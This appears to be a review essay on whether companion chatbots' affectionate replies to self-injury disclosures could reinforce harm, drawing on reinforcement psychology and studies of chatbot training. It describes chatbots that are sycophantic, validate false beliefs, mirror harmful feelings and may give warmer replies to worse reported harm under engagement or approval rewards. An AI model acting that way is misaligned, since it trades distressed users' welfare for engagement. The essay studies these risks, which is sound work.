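# Conversational agents as social reinforcers of harmful behaviour under engagement optimization

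## Reinforcement, self-injury and companion chatbots

Reinforcement occurs when the consequences of a behaviour make it more likely to happen again. Psychologists use the idea to explain how habits form and persist. Clinical researchers have applied it to self-injury, which may continue partly because it relieves distress and partly, for some people, because it brings attention and care. Companion chatbots, which people treat as friends, partners or confidants, also supply attention and affectionate words, at any hour and within seconds. Whether their replies could strengthen harmful behaviour depends on how people learn from consequences and how developers train the chatbots.

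### How consequences strengthen behaviour

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. Suppose conversation lulls at lunch with colleagues (the antecedent, or situation just before), someone tells a joke (the behaviour), and the table laughs (the consequence). If that person tells jokes more often as a result, the laughter is a reinforcer. The lull prompts the joke, but the laughter affects whether the person jokes again. *Team behaviors in emergency care*, which applies the same scheme to hospital staff, explains that the consequence determines whether a behaviour is likely to recur in a similar situation.

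Laughter here is positive reinforcement, where "positive" means only that the behaviour adds something. The joke may also end an awkward silence, and if that relief leads to more jokes, the process is negative reinforcement, in which the behaviour removes something unpleasant. People often confuse negative reinforcement, which makes behaviour more frequent, with punishment, which makes it less frequent. If the colleagues stop laughing altogether, the jokes should gradually stop too, a process psychologists call extinction.

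The laughter also has to depend on the joke. Contingency is how much more likely a consequence is after a given behaviour than without it, and Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, writes it as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(O|R) − P(O|¬R)

Here O is the outcome, R is the response, and ¬R is its absence. Suppose people at a table laugh in eight lulls out of ten when there is a joke and in one out of ten when there is none. Then ΔP is 0.7. At another table, people laugh in eight lulls out of ten whether or not there is a joke. The joker hears more laughter overall there, but ΔP is zero because joking does not make laughter more likely.

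Cesarano combines contingency with other familiar influences on learning. In a slightly condensed form, the average strengthening each time the behaviour occurs is

α × (γλ)^k × u × m × ΔP

where α is how readily the person learns, k is the delay before the first sign of a reward, γλ is a number that makes longer delays count for less, u is the value of the reward, and m is the person's present appetite for it. Because the terms multiply, a value near zero for any one of them nearly cancels the rest. Cesarano offers this as a hypothesis to test in therapy for autistic people, and the formula assumes that free rewards resemble earned ones and arrive without a signal of their own. Still, it gives a compact reason why the sheer amount of warmth in a person's life is a poor guide to what that warmth reinforces.

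Real audiences laugh only some of the time. This is an intermittent schedule, in which the reinforcer follows only some instances of a behaviour. Behaviour that people or animals learn this way tends to last longer once the reinforcer stops. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one possible reason, that it takes more unrewarded attempts to notice the change. If every joke used to get a laugh, three silences in a row are a clear sign that something has changed. If only one in five did, three silences in a row happen about half the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and it takes about fourteen for the probability to fall below one in twenty.

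*Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* notes that researchers have tested this persistence mainly in animals. Slot machines are the usual human example, but the evidence there is also sparse, according to work reviewed in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*. Intermittent attention would plausibly maintain a behaviour longer than constant attention, but applying this to conversation is still an extrapolation.

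### Reinforcement without intention

Reinforcement can change people's behaviour even when they aren't seeking the reinforcer and don't notice its effect. In *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects without Their Observation*, Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959) studied a twitch of the left thumb so small that only electrodes could detect it. Their volunteers listened to music through headphones with a loud hum on top. Whenever the twitch occurred, an experimenter pressed a key that silenced the hum for 15 seconds or, if it was already silent, delayed its return. Over an hour, the twitches became more frequent in ten of the twelve people with usable records. Three participants, who knew only that the study concerned noise and bodily tension, were astounded to learn that they had been controlling the hum. Another, whose task was to find the effective response, wrongly credited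 a routine of rowing his hands, wriggling his ankles, shifting his jaw and breathing out.

Hefferline's experiment was small and tested escape from noise. It lost half of its 24 volunteers to faulty equipment, stray signals and fidgeting, and a thumb twitch is very different from confiding in a friend. A study by the psychologist Greenspoon is closer to conversation but more disputed. A listener murmured approval whenever a speaker used a plural noun, and plural nouns became more common, apparently without the speakers realising. Critics doubted that the interviews had probed awareness thoroughly, and some replications failed. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a 2025 blog essay from ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts, recounts this dispute and holds that Hefferline's work settled it. That seems too strong for social behaviour. But the dispute is about awareness, and the claim that reinforcement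 can work without *intention* is easier to defend, because a person may know that crying brings comfort and still not cry in order to get it.

The difference between a behaviour's function and its purpose matters a great deal for self-injury. The claim that attention maintains a behaviour describes what tends to follow the behaviour and what happens to its frequency. It does not imply that anyone is being manipulative. *Self-Injury* (Nock, 2010), a review of the clinical research, likewise separates the "function" of a behaviour, meaning the events before and after it that influence it, from its alleged purpose. The review also lists a desire to manipulate others among the traditional explanations of self-injury, most of which lack empirical support.

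### Nonsuicidal self-injury and its four functions

Nonsuicidal self-injury (NSSI) is deliberate damage to one's own body without intent to die. Suicidal behaviour involves at least some such intent. The boundary is hard to draw because researchers depend largely on people's own reports of their intent, and people can be ambivalent. Nock explains that most researchers and clinicians, by convention, class an act as suicidal if there is any evidence of any intent to die, because they prefer to overestimate the danger.

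Estimates of how common NSSI is vary with the definition and the way researchers ask. Zhu, Qian and Yan (2026), in *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm*, put it at about 17–18% of adolescents worldwide. Among adults, *The functions of nonsuicidal self-injury* gives a lifetime figure of about 4–6%. The behaviour most often begins between 12 and 14, according to Nock. Although NSSI involves no suicidal intent, Zhu and colleagues stress that it is among the strongest predictors of future suicide attempts.

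The four-function model, which Nock and the psychologist Mitchell Prinstein set out in 2004, is the most widely used behavioural explanation of why people repeatedly injure themselves. *The Four-Function Model of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury* (Bentley, Nock and Barlow, 2014) arranges the model along two dimensions. Reinforcement is automatic when the behaviour changes the person's own state directly, and social when it works through other people. Either kind can be negative or positive, in the same senses as for the jokes. The examples below follow Nock and *Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Adolescence*.

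| | Negative reinforcement: something unwanted lessens or stops | Positive reinforcement: something wanted appears or grows |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic** | Tension or anger eases | Someone who felt numb feels alive |
| **Social** | An argument ends | A friend or parent offers attention and support |

The same act can serve several functions at once, and its functions can differ from person to person. Relief from painful emotion is by far the most commonly reported function. *The functions of nonsuicidal self-injury* says that more than 90% of people who self-injure report it. That work also argues for two broad factors instead of four functions. Bentley and colleagues considered the social half of the four-function model only moderately understood.

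A chatbot's attention would fit most naturally in the bottom right-hand cell. That placement assumes a chatbot's attention can reinforce behaviour as a person's does, because social positive reinforcement means strengthening by what *other people* add. A program that writes "I'm so glad you told me" may or may not have the same effect as a friend who says it. Talking to a chatbot could also ease distress directly, in which case the relief would reinforce the talking, regardless of how the person felt about the chatbot's affection.

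### Companion chatbots and the people who use them

Companies such as Replika and Character.AI design chatbots as companions and market them for social purposes, and users can treat them as friends or romantic partners. People also turn to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for comfort. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Virginia legislature, defines the two types separately but concludes that the distinction is not useful for policy, because the same underlying technology and design features produce the risks in both. "Companion chatbot" here covers any conversational agent offered or used as a friend, partner or confidant, including a homework assistant that a user starts to confide in.

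This use is common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey does not establish whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, whether chatbots affect their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

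*Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a separate survey by Young Life of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. A similar share, more than a third, had an AI companion, and most of that group found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. People often keep self-injury private, so that ease of confiding may matter more here than the share who have a companion.

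Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional or social purposes depend heavily on the wording of the question. JCOTS cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 14% of US adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. "The Rise of AI Companions" (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social involvement with chatbots. Neither percentage measures the rate of harmful disclosures, meaning messages in which a user reports an urge, plan or act that harms the user or someone else.

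### How user reactions become a reward

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers then train it further to answer people usefully and appropriately. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies to a message and a scoring procedure gives each reply a number, called the reward. Over many rounds, an algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever kinds of reply score highly more probable. This process shares more than a name with the reinforcement at the lunch table. Cesarano notes that psychology and machine learning share a family of rules in which the gap between expected and actual reward drives learning.

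The scores can come from reviewers or users. Reviewers may compare pairs of replies, and developers may train a second model to predict which one the reviewers would prefer. An approval signal is a user's immediate verdict on a reply, such as a thumbs-up, used as training reward. Developers might instead reward replies that precede more messages, a longer session or a return visit the next day. Engagement optimization is training or choosing models so that users send more messages, stay longer or return more often. Choosing models this way doesn't require any reward during training. In version selection, a company shows two finished models to different groups of users, compares their reactions and releases the one that does better.

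A user might write to a chatbot at midnight about a miserable day. The chatbot could offer sympathy and suggest getting some sleep and ringing a friend in the morning, or it could offer the same sympathy and ask to hear more. If the second reply leads to twenty further messages, a reward based on message counts favours it, however the user feels the next day. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings might favour either reply. Neither measure directly records whether the user is better off, and for someone in distress, either could be a poor guide to their welfare.

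JCOTS describes an emerging consensus among scholars that designing for maximum engagement is a policy concern. The features it associates with emotional and relational risks include prolonged conversations and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. It reports little evidence so far that such features *cause* harm across whole populations.

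When a chatbot is trained with rewards for engagement or approval, users' reactions reinforce its behaviour, and its replies may reinforce theirs. Each user learns from one relationship over days or weeks, but the model learns from many users combined, so a style of reply that holds some users' attention can reach people who never rewarded it.

### Disclosure, act and escalation

When a chatbot responds tenderly to someone who discloses harmful behaviour, the act directly before its reply is the disclosure. Disclosure is often good because it can be a step towards help, and Nock cites research in which asking people about self-injury did not make self-injurious thoughts or behaviour more likely. Many clinicians would be pleased if warmth did no more than make a frightened person more willing to talk.

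Self-injury and disclosing it are separate behaviours. In one study that Nock describes, adolescents who self-injured kept electronic diaries, reporting thoughts of self-injury about five times a week and acts once or twice. A person could disclose any of these thoughts or acts, or none. A chatbot's warmth would reinforce the act only if it depended on the act, for example if "I hurt myself" brought more tenderness than "I wanted to and didn't". The reply might also come hours after the act, which should weaken learning unless the person already expects the comfort when deciding whether to self-injure.

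Nock describes self-injury as ranging from mild to severe, frequent injury that impairs a person's life. A chatbot could reward escalation along this range if its replies became longer or more loving as the reported injuries became worse, even if it responded equally kindly to urges and acts. A user might then learn to report more serious harm or to do it, and the chatbot could not easily distinguish the two because it has only the user's words to go on.

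Evidence about one of these behaviours therefore cannot replace evidence about the others. A finding that people open up to warm chatbots would not show that warm chatbots cause injuries, and a finding that a model gives its most affectionate replies to the worst news would not show that those replies change anyone's behaviour. The questions are whether a companion chatbot's attention can reinforce harmful disclosures, and through them harmful acts or their escalation, as human attention may; whether engagement optimization would strengthen that effect; and how developers could reward a model for being kind without making its kindness depend on harm.

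## Three views of a warm reply to a harmful disclosure

Suppose someone tells a companion chatbot that they have hurt themselves, and it replies with several affectionate sentences and an offer to keep talking. One view is that the affection could make another injury, or at least another such message, more likely. A second is that the person needed a kind reply and a cool one would have done damage. A third blames the objective the developer trained the model on and regards the warmth itself as harmless. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification. Much of the work behind them concerns other subjects, such as paranoid beliefs, obsessive doubts or ordinary life advice, so applying it to self-injury takes some extrapolation.

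### Affection as a reward

For affection to reward harm, four things have to be true of the same person at once:

1. Attention is a reinforcer for them.
2. A chatbot's attention works as attention, at least to some degree.
3. They get more of it, or a warmer kind, after harmful disclosures than after other messages.
4. Nothing better competes with it, such as a friend who listens or an easier way to get the same care.

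The third condition is contingency, and a chatbot that is equally loving about everything doesn't meet it.

People can easily overrate a chain like this. If each of the four conditions had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be only about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But they probably aren't independent. A very isolated person might value any attention, take a chatbot's attention seriously and get little attention elsewhere, so the first, second and fourth conditions could easily hold together. The view could then be right about only a small group of users.

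There are hints that the first condition holds for some people. *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury* reports that signs of social connection in people's language became rarer before they injured themselves and more common right afterwards, and treats this as support for self-injury having a partly social function. But people might mention others more after an injury because they are asking for help.

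The closest argument on the second and fourth conditions comes from work on obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD). When someone with OCD asks a relative whether the door is locked, the answer relieves the doubt, and the relief makes them more likely to ask again. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, point out that relatives get tired of this but a chatbot doesn't, and that the person can regenerate its answer until it fits the exact fear. They suggest judging any source of reassurance, human or not, by how fast it answers, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the worry, what it costs, and how many times it will answer before it declines. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI* describes much the same loop in anxiety.

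Zaboski and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say that no study has tested whether a chatbot's reassurance interferes with the learning that OCD therapy depends on. They also don't discuss self-injury. Applying their argument to it means replacing relief from doubt with affection, which is a different reinforcer and might work less well from a machine. They expect their account to be weaker where reinforcement is largely automatic, as in compulsive hair-pulling, because the relief comes mainly from the act. This is a reason to doubt that the account applies well to self-injury, where relief is also the most common function.

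The third condition requires evidence about what chatbots write. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots' replies in vulnerable conversations, cites research suggesting that these chatbots can mirror harmful feelings instead of moderating them. Mirroring is concerning, but it isn't the same as responding to worse news with *more* affection.

### Escalation when words fail

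Nock proposes that people may hurt themselves to communicate distress because self-injury can be a stronger signal than speech, and that they may arrive at it by stages. A person talks about a problem and gets no useful response, so they shout or cry. If that fails, they may move to physical signals, and eventually to self-injury. If others finally respond then, their response reinforces the self-injury and the person is likely to do it again.

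In the studies Nock reviews, people who self-injured had more difficulty producing words and expressing emotion than others did, and their families were more hostile and critical than comparison families. Weak signals may therefore have failed because some of these people struggled to say what was wrong, and some said it to people who didn't respond well. These findings fit the conditions in which escalation could occur, but they don't show it occurring, and Nock acknowledged that researchers had hardly studied the process.

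Steggals, Lawler and Graham (2019) describe a similar case in *The social life of self‐injury*. Debra, a 23-year-old, grew up in a family that didn't talk about emotions. When she began injuring herself at school, she kept it secret from everyone except her best friend, hoping it would bring them closer. She called it "a wordless way of showing that you're not okay". This is one person's account, looking back over several years, and it fits more than one function because Debra also described using self-injury to control anger.

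If people escalate because talking doesn't work, a listener who always answers ought to help. Someone who can write "I feel awful" at 3 a.m. and get a sympathetic reply within seconds has less reason to send a stronger signal. Nock, writing in 2010, doesn't make this prediction, but it seems to follow from his account and counts against the view that warmth is dangerous.

The prediction depends on how the listener responds. If mentioning a bad day brings two kind sentences and reporting an injury brings ten, the person still has an incentive to escalate, even though ordinary words also get a kind reply. The reply also has to be one the person wants. Debra wanted affection from particular people, and a chatbot's sympathy might not have satisfied that wish. Because users mostly reach a chatbot through text, they would usually escalate by writing a stronger message. Escalation might therefore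 appear first in what people report, and only later, or never, in what they do.

### Beliefs that feed back

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a different kind of escalation, in which the chatbot is too agreeable. A *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In their "bidirectional belief amplification" framework, a user expresses a doubtful belief and the chatbot tends to validate it. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and returns with a firmer version. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so the firmer version makes its next reply more extreme too. The same loop can deepen the user's sense of a relationship with the chatbot and their isolation from other people.

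Dohnány and colleagues illustrated the loop with a simulation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played a user with a set degree of paranoia, while another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows how two language models can influence each other when instructed to play these roles, but, as the researchers recognise, it provides little evidence about human thinking.

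They use "reinforcement" to mean that a belief becomes firmer, not that a consequence makes a behaviour more frequent, and they don't claim that chatbots reward harmful disclosures. But the loop could help create the conditions for such a reward. A user who comes to believe that only the chatbot understands them will take its attention more seriously and may look for less attention elsewhere, which would make the second and fourth conditions in the chain more likely to hold.

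Zhu and colleagues apply the framework to self-harm more directly. They worry that someone might come to a chatbot for implicit permission to continue and take its neutral, accepting manner as endorsement. They also describe "functional fixation", in which talking about what self-injury does for a person strengthens the belief that nothing else would work. Both problems, they say, have analogues in existing clinical and online settings, and the safeguards against them still need testing. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, add that developers train the model towards users' preferences while users turn towards whatever the model reinforces.

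### Warmth as protection

The case for warmth is that if someone injures themselves to escape unbearable feelings, a kind reply that eases those feelings removes some of the reason to do it. Most people who injure themselves report that it relieves painful feelings, and *Reframing adolescent self-harm as a functional continuum* also treats this relief as the central function. In a schools survey that Steggals and colleagues cite, 72.8% of respondents gave reasons such as relief from a terrible state of mind, while 24% said they had wanted some attention. However, the survey counted suicide attempts as well as self-injury.

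Timing makes this more plausible. Nock reports that thoughts of self-injury typically come when a person is alone and upset after a stressful event. In the diary study of adolescents, about 85% of those thoughts lasted less than an hour. A therapist or friend may be unavailable during that hour, but a chatbot can reply. The two views therefore disagree less about a warm reply to "I want to hurt myself", which comes before the act and competes with it, than about a warm reply to "I just did", which could reward it.

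A sympathetic chatbot may also reach people whom clinics don't. Zhu and colleagues note that people who self-harm often avoid clinical contact because they fear stigma, involuntary hospitalization or losing control over what happens next. Someone who will talk only to a chatbot is at least talking, and the chatbot could encourage them to contact a person. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a satisfying conversation could delay human care, and they treat the possible benefit as untested.

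*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of why people might prefer such a listener. It studied 18 US-based adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. All gave initial interviews, some also joined focus groups, and eight kept diaries for four weeks. Participants valued the immediate replies, the low cost and the help in putting feelings into words. One felt no shame with a chatbot but felt judged by people even when they weren't judging. Another avoided complaining to friends in case they grew tired of it. Some had left therapy because of its cost. People in this position may have no realistic alternative to a chatbot for sympathy.

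*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that an inappropriate response to a sensitive disclosure may worsen distress. It describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and classed over half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. Those replies weren't necessarily cold, but the reinforcement account implies that a cold reply has a particular danger, because if it punishes anything, it punishes the disclosure. Someone who injures themselves for relief would still get the relief, but they might stop telling anyone, and the chatbot's conversation logs would then appear to show an improvement.

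Another case in *The social life of self‐injury* shows how one person can respond early and reliably to another. Rachel, a school nurse, discovered that her teenage daughter Mia was injuring herself, and neither could bear to say the words. They devised a code of symbols, which Mia sent by text or left in notes on the kitchen table. One symbol meant that she was thinking of self-harm, and Rachel would come upstairs to try coping strategies with her. Rachel says the code helped Mia to stop and brought them closer.

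Supporters of warmth can point out that Mia improved when someone responded to her. Supporters of the reinforcement view can reply that the code let Mia get her mother's attention by sending a message before any injury, which is roughly what they would recommend. The case doesn't show which view is right. It is also one mother's account, and Mia had a mental health worker at the time.

### The objection from stigma

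Some critics reject the reinforcement account because it seems to revive the accusation that people who self-injure are "attention-seeking". Steggals and colleagues describe how the phrase implies fraudulent, selfish manipulation and how people use it to dismiss genuine distress. People who self-injure get no help if they hide their injuries, and are doubted if they let someone see them. Researchers have sometimes used similar language. *Using photo-elicitation to understand reasons for repeated self-harm* refers to a model in which people use self-harm to "influence or manipulate" those around them, and argues that such models fail to explain how the study's own participants used self-harm as a language for what they couldn't say.

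One reply is to keep the social explanation but drop the accusation. Louise Pembroke, who has written about her own self-harm, says that if attention means someone listening and taking her seriously, she seeks it like the rest of the human race. Steggals and colleagues develop this into the idea of attention as *recognition*, and conclude that self-injury can be both an expression of authentic distress and a form of communication. They also quote the psychologists Klonsky and Muehlenkamp, who observe that a person may not be fully aware that other people's reactions are reinforcing the behaviour. If so, reinforcement gives no grounds for blame. Avoiding the subject also has a drawback, as Nock suspects that fear of adding to the stigma is one reason research on social signalling is scarce.

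This reply seems right about the hypothesis but is less reassuring about how people might apply it. A developer could conclude from the hypothesis that chatbots should become distant whenever someone mentions self-injury. That rule would treat all users as if attention maintained their behaviour, including the larger number who injure themselves mainly to manage their feelings.

### The training objective

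A third group of writers would ask how the chatbot came to write that affectionate reply. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers train models largely on what people prefer in the moment. The raters who compare replies usually don't see what happens to the user afterwards, and they tend to favour agreement and reassurance. Regret, progress towards a goal or a repaired friendship might take weeks to appear, and by then it is hard to work out which of many replies contributed (a credit-assignment problem). Training therefore relies on immediate preferences, which are plentiful, and business measures such as retention reinforce this tendency.

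Anderson and colleagues accept empathic support but distinguish it from *endorsement*, and they object that training on momentary preferences produces models that conflate the two. "That sounds unbearable" is support, while "You're right that nobody else cares" endorses a belief that may be false. They want developers to offer an opt-in mode that optimizes for users' long-term well-being.

Vecchione and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their interviews. Most of their participants had started with tasks such as work or school assignments and drifted into confiding. One realised what was happening only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Participants described benefits, but also dependency and one-sided validation, and some carried on despite knowing the risks because other support was too expensive or too hard to reach. The researchers blame the design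 and its incentives more than any single reply, and emphasise the default validation, constant availability and lack of anything that helps a user stop.

The interviews are good evidence of how these features felt to 18 people, but they can't show that training for engagement produced the features, because nobody compared models trained for different objectives. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about the cause in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They list misaligned objectives alongside commercial incentives, rushed design and the digital nature of the companions as possible causes, and they present the links from causes to harms as hypotheses.

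None of these three works claims that engagement training makes chatbots reward self-injury, but it could if developers reward models for keeping people in conversation and affection keeps people talking longest when they are in distress. Training could then make chatbots most affectionate at those moments. On this view, a chatbot with the same average warmth would be safe if it were no warmer to users in distress than at other times.

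Some evidence suggests that engagement optimization is not solely to blame. Vecchione and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users disclosed vulnerability. Dohnány and colleagues add that the models in this research also became more inclined to promote conspiracy theories and validate false beliefs. The training aimed at warmth, not at longer conversations. Sycophancy is not the same as affection that depends on harm, but the result weakens the claim that warmth causes problems only when models are optimized for engagement.

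### What developers say they optimize

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) denies the simplest version of the charge, that the company's goal is to hold people's attention. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The August post also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

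The same post says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. Return visits are a form of engagement, but the post doesn't say that the company trains or selects models to increase them. They are also hard to interpret when a user is in distress, because the figures don't distinguish a person who comes back every night because the last conversation helped from one who comes back because they have nobody else.

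OpenAI also admits that an update earlier in 2025 made the model too agreeable. The company withdrew it and changed how it used feedback. According to Vecchione and colleagues, OpenAI later said it had not considered this excessive agreement a serious enough safety concern to block the launch. The episode suggests that a developer can be sincere about not maximizing time spent and still release a model that flatters people. Dohnány and colleagues, three of whom work for Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, see sycophancy as an example of "proxy failure", in which optimizing a simple measure pulls a system away from the goal the measure stands for. A model can learn to get thumbs-up ratings without serving the complicated set of human values they stand for.

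Other companies have had different aims. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimized it for engagement. So the third view may fit some products much better than others.

### Where the views part

Surveys of existing users can't easily show which of these views is right. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025; not the Elon University report of the same title) found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, more strongly among people who disclosed more about themselves (interaction β = −0.38, p = 0.002). Confiding in a chatbot may do harm, or unhappy people may look for companionship and have more to confide, a possibility the study raises.

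The views make different predictions about what would happen if someone changed the replies or the training:

| Question | Affection rewards harm | Warmth protects | The objective is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if replies to harmful disclosures become cooler? | Fewer disclosures and, for some people, fewer injuries | Fewer disclosures, but as many injuries or more | Little lasting benefit, because training still favours whatever holds users |
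| What happens if replies stay warm but no longer vary with the severity of harm? | The risk falls | Little changes, provided people still feel supported | The risk falls, but retraining on engagement may bring it back |
| Is a warm model safe if its developer never trains or selects for engagement? | Only if its warmth doesn't follow harm for some other reason | Yes, if it also helps people to find human support | Mostly yes |

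The last row contains a subtle disagreement. People tend to respond more tenderly to worse news, and a model trained on human writing might do the same. Its replies could then be warmer when the harm disclosed is worse, even without any reward for engagement, and removing that reward wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

The first two views could both be right, about different people. A warm reply might comfort one user when they are in danger and slightly strengthen another's habit of reporting injuries, or of injuring themselves. A developer has to set the chatbot's manner for both, usually without being able to tell them apart, so the decision depends on how common each kind of user is and how much harm the wrong reply would do to each.

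## Does attention from other people maintain self-injury?

The most direct test of whether attention maintains self-injury is to respond to the behaviour with attention for a while, then stop, and see whether it rises and falls accordingly. Researchers have done this with people who have developmental disabilities. To study non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) in other people, they have mostly asked participants why they injure themselves or had them keep diaries. These methods give weaker evidence about reinforcement because they don't change the attention a person gets.

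### Experiments that control attention

A functional analysis is an experiment on one person. In the version that the behaviour analyst Brian Iwata and colleagues developed in the early 1980s, an adult runs several kinds of short session, which differ in what follows self-injury:

- **Attention:** The adult sits nearby, apparently busy, and responds only after self-injury, with a few words of concern and a brief touch.
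- **Demand:** The adult sets a learning task and briefly stops it after self-injury.
- **Alone:** Nobody else is in the room, and there is nothing to do.
- **Play:** The adult offers company and toys freely and asks for nothing. This is the comparison.

The researcher repeats the sessions and compares the rates of self-injury. If someone injures themselves often in the attention sessions and hardly ever in the others, attention is probably the reinforcer. A high rate only in the demand sessions suggests that escape from the task is the reinforcer. A high rate when the person is alone, or in every kind of session, suggests automatic reinforcement, because the behaviour continues without anyone reacting to it.

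This is strong causal evidence because the adult controls when the person gets attention. But in the attention session, the person gets little attention until they self-injure, which increases "appetite" in Cesarano's formula. The session can show that attention reinforces someone's self-injury when they are short of attention, but not how often that happens at home.

Iwata and colleagues (1994), in *The functions of self-injurious behavior*, summarized 152 of these analyses from an 11-year period. All the participants had developmental disabilities, and others had referred them for assessment or treatment. The average person went through 26 sessions over six and a half hours. In 145 cases the rates either differed between conditions or stayed high throughout, which allowed the researchers to identify a function:

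| What maintained the self-injury | Cases | Share of 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from tasks or other unpleasant situations | 58 | 38% |
| Attention, food or objects | 40 | 26% |
| Automatic reinforcement | 39 | 26% |
| More than one of these | 8 | 5% |
| Unclear | 7 | 5% |

The table groups attention with food and objects in one row. Even if attention explained every case in that row and played a part in all eight cases with several functions, it would be involved in 48 of the 152 cases, or 32%. The sample also included only people whose self-injury was serious enough for a referral. Still, the experiments show that what other people do can maintain self-injury in some people, and that attention is sometimes what maintains it.

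There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to NSSI more widely. Many people with severe developmental disabilities speak little and depend on carers, so they may have few other ways to get someone's attention. Their self-injury can also be frequent enough for an observer to measure in a 15-minute session. NSSI is usually rarer and more private, and a person may think about it beforehand and hide it afterwards. Researchers also couldn't ethically wait for a distressed teenager to self-injure to test whether sympathy made it more frequent.

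Another difference is that escape was the most common function in the experiments, while people with NSSI most often report relief from painful feelings. The populations and the methods both differ, so it's hard to know how much of the contrast comes from each.

### What people say about their reasons

In 2004 Nock and Prinstein tested their four-function scheme with 108 adolescents in a psychiatric inpatient unit, 89 of whom had injured themselves. The adolescents completed the Functional Assessment of Self-Mutilation, which asks how often a person has self-injured for each reason on a list. Nock and Prinstein then used factor analysis to check whether the reasons grouped together in their scheme also tended to be reported together, and the results supported the scheme. Most of the adolescents gave automatic reasons, and a sizable share also gave social ones.

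Later studies have divided the reasons differently. *The functions of nonsuicidal self-injury* argued for two broad factors, based on samples of 946 and 211 patients. The smaller group answered the same questionnaire that Nock and Prinstein used. *Unraveling Non-Suicidal Self-Injury Functions Through Network Analysis* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found five groups of reasons among 265 inpatients aged 16 to 25 in Beijing. In one group, social influence, the strongest link was between wanting attention and wanting to show hurt. Releasing frustration was the most central reason overall.

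Social reasons for self-injury form a recognizable group in several samples, regardless of how many other groups there are. This grouping shows which explanations people tend to give together. Someone who ticks "to get attention" and "to get help" may have received neither, and the answers can't show whether attention made the next injury more likely.

Taylor, Jomar and colleagues (2018) combined 46 studies in *A meta-analysis of the prevalence of different functions of non-suicidal self-injury*, the largest synthesis of these answers. They estimated that 66–81% of people who self-injure report intrapersonal functions, such as managing emotions or punishing themselves, and 33–56% report interpersonal functions. People often report both kinds, so the percentages needn't add up to 100%.

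The range for interpersonal functions is a poor estimate of how many people self-injure for attention, because these functions include communicating distress, influencing others and punishing them. Communicating distress was the most common, and Taylor and colleagues treated it as a more passive function that does not have to be aimed at any particular response. A person might want someone to know how bad things are without wanting comfort, or might want comfort but get an argument instead.

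Taylor and colleagues' counting method could also make the range too low. When a study listed several reasons in one category, they used only the percentage for the most commonly endorsed reason. If 30% of participants wanted to show their pain and 20% wanted help, they counted 30%, although as many as 50% might have endorsed at least one of these reasons.

The choice of questionnaire also made a large difference to endorsement rates. The questionnaire that Nock and Prinstein used has a "rarely" option, which the meta-analysis didn't count as endorsement. The Inventory of Statements About Self-injury, another common questionnaire, has no option between "not relevant" and "somewhat relevant" and produced higher rates. University students endorsed both kinds of function less often than other groups did. After the researchers accounted for the questionnaire and for student samples, the results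 for interpersonal functions still varied considerably between studies.

People may also be unwilling to report social reasons. Armiento and colleagues (2014) note that some people hide self-injury because they fear others will call them attention-seeking, and the same fear could affect their answers to a questionnaire. In a doctoral thesis, *Untangling the Impact of Social Context on Non-suicidal Self-injury*, Turner (2015) compared people's reasons for self-injury with their scores on a scale that measures how much people tend to present themselves favourably. People with higher scores were more likely to say they self-injured to manage emotions (r = 0.35) and less likely to say they did it to bond with peers (r = −0.30) or for revenge (r = −0.33). The correlation with interpersonal reasons as a whole was weaker and could easily have been due to chance (r = −0.17, p = .21).

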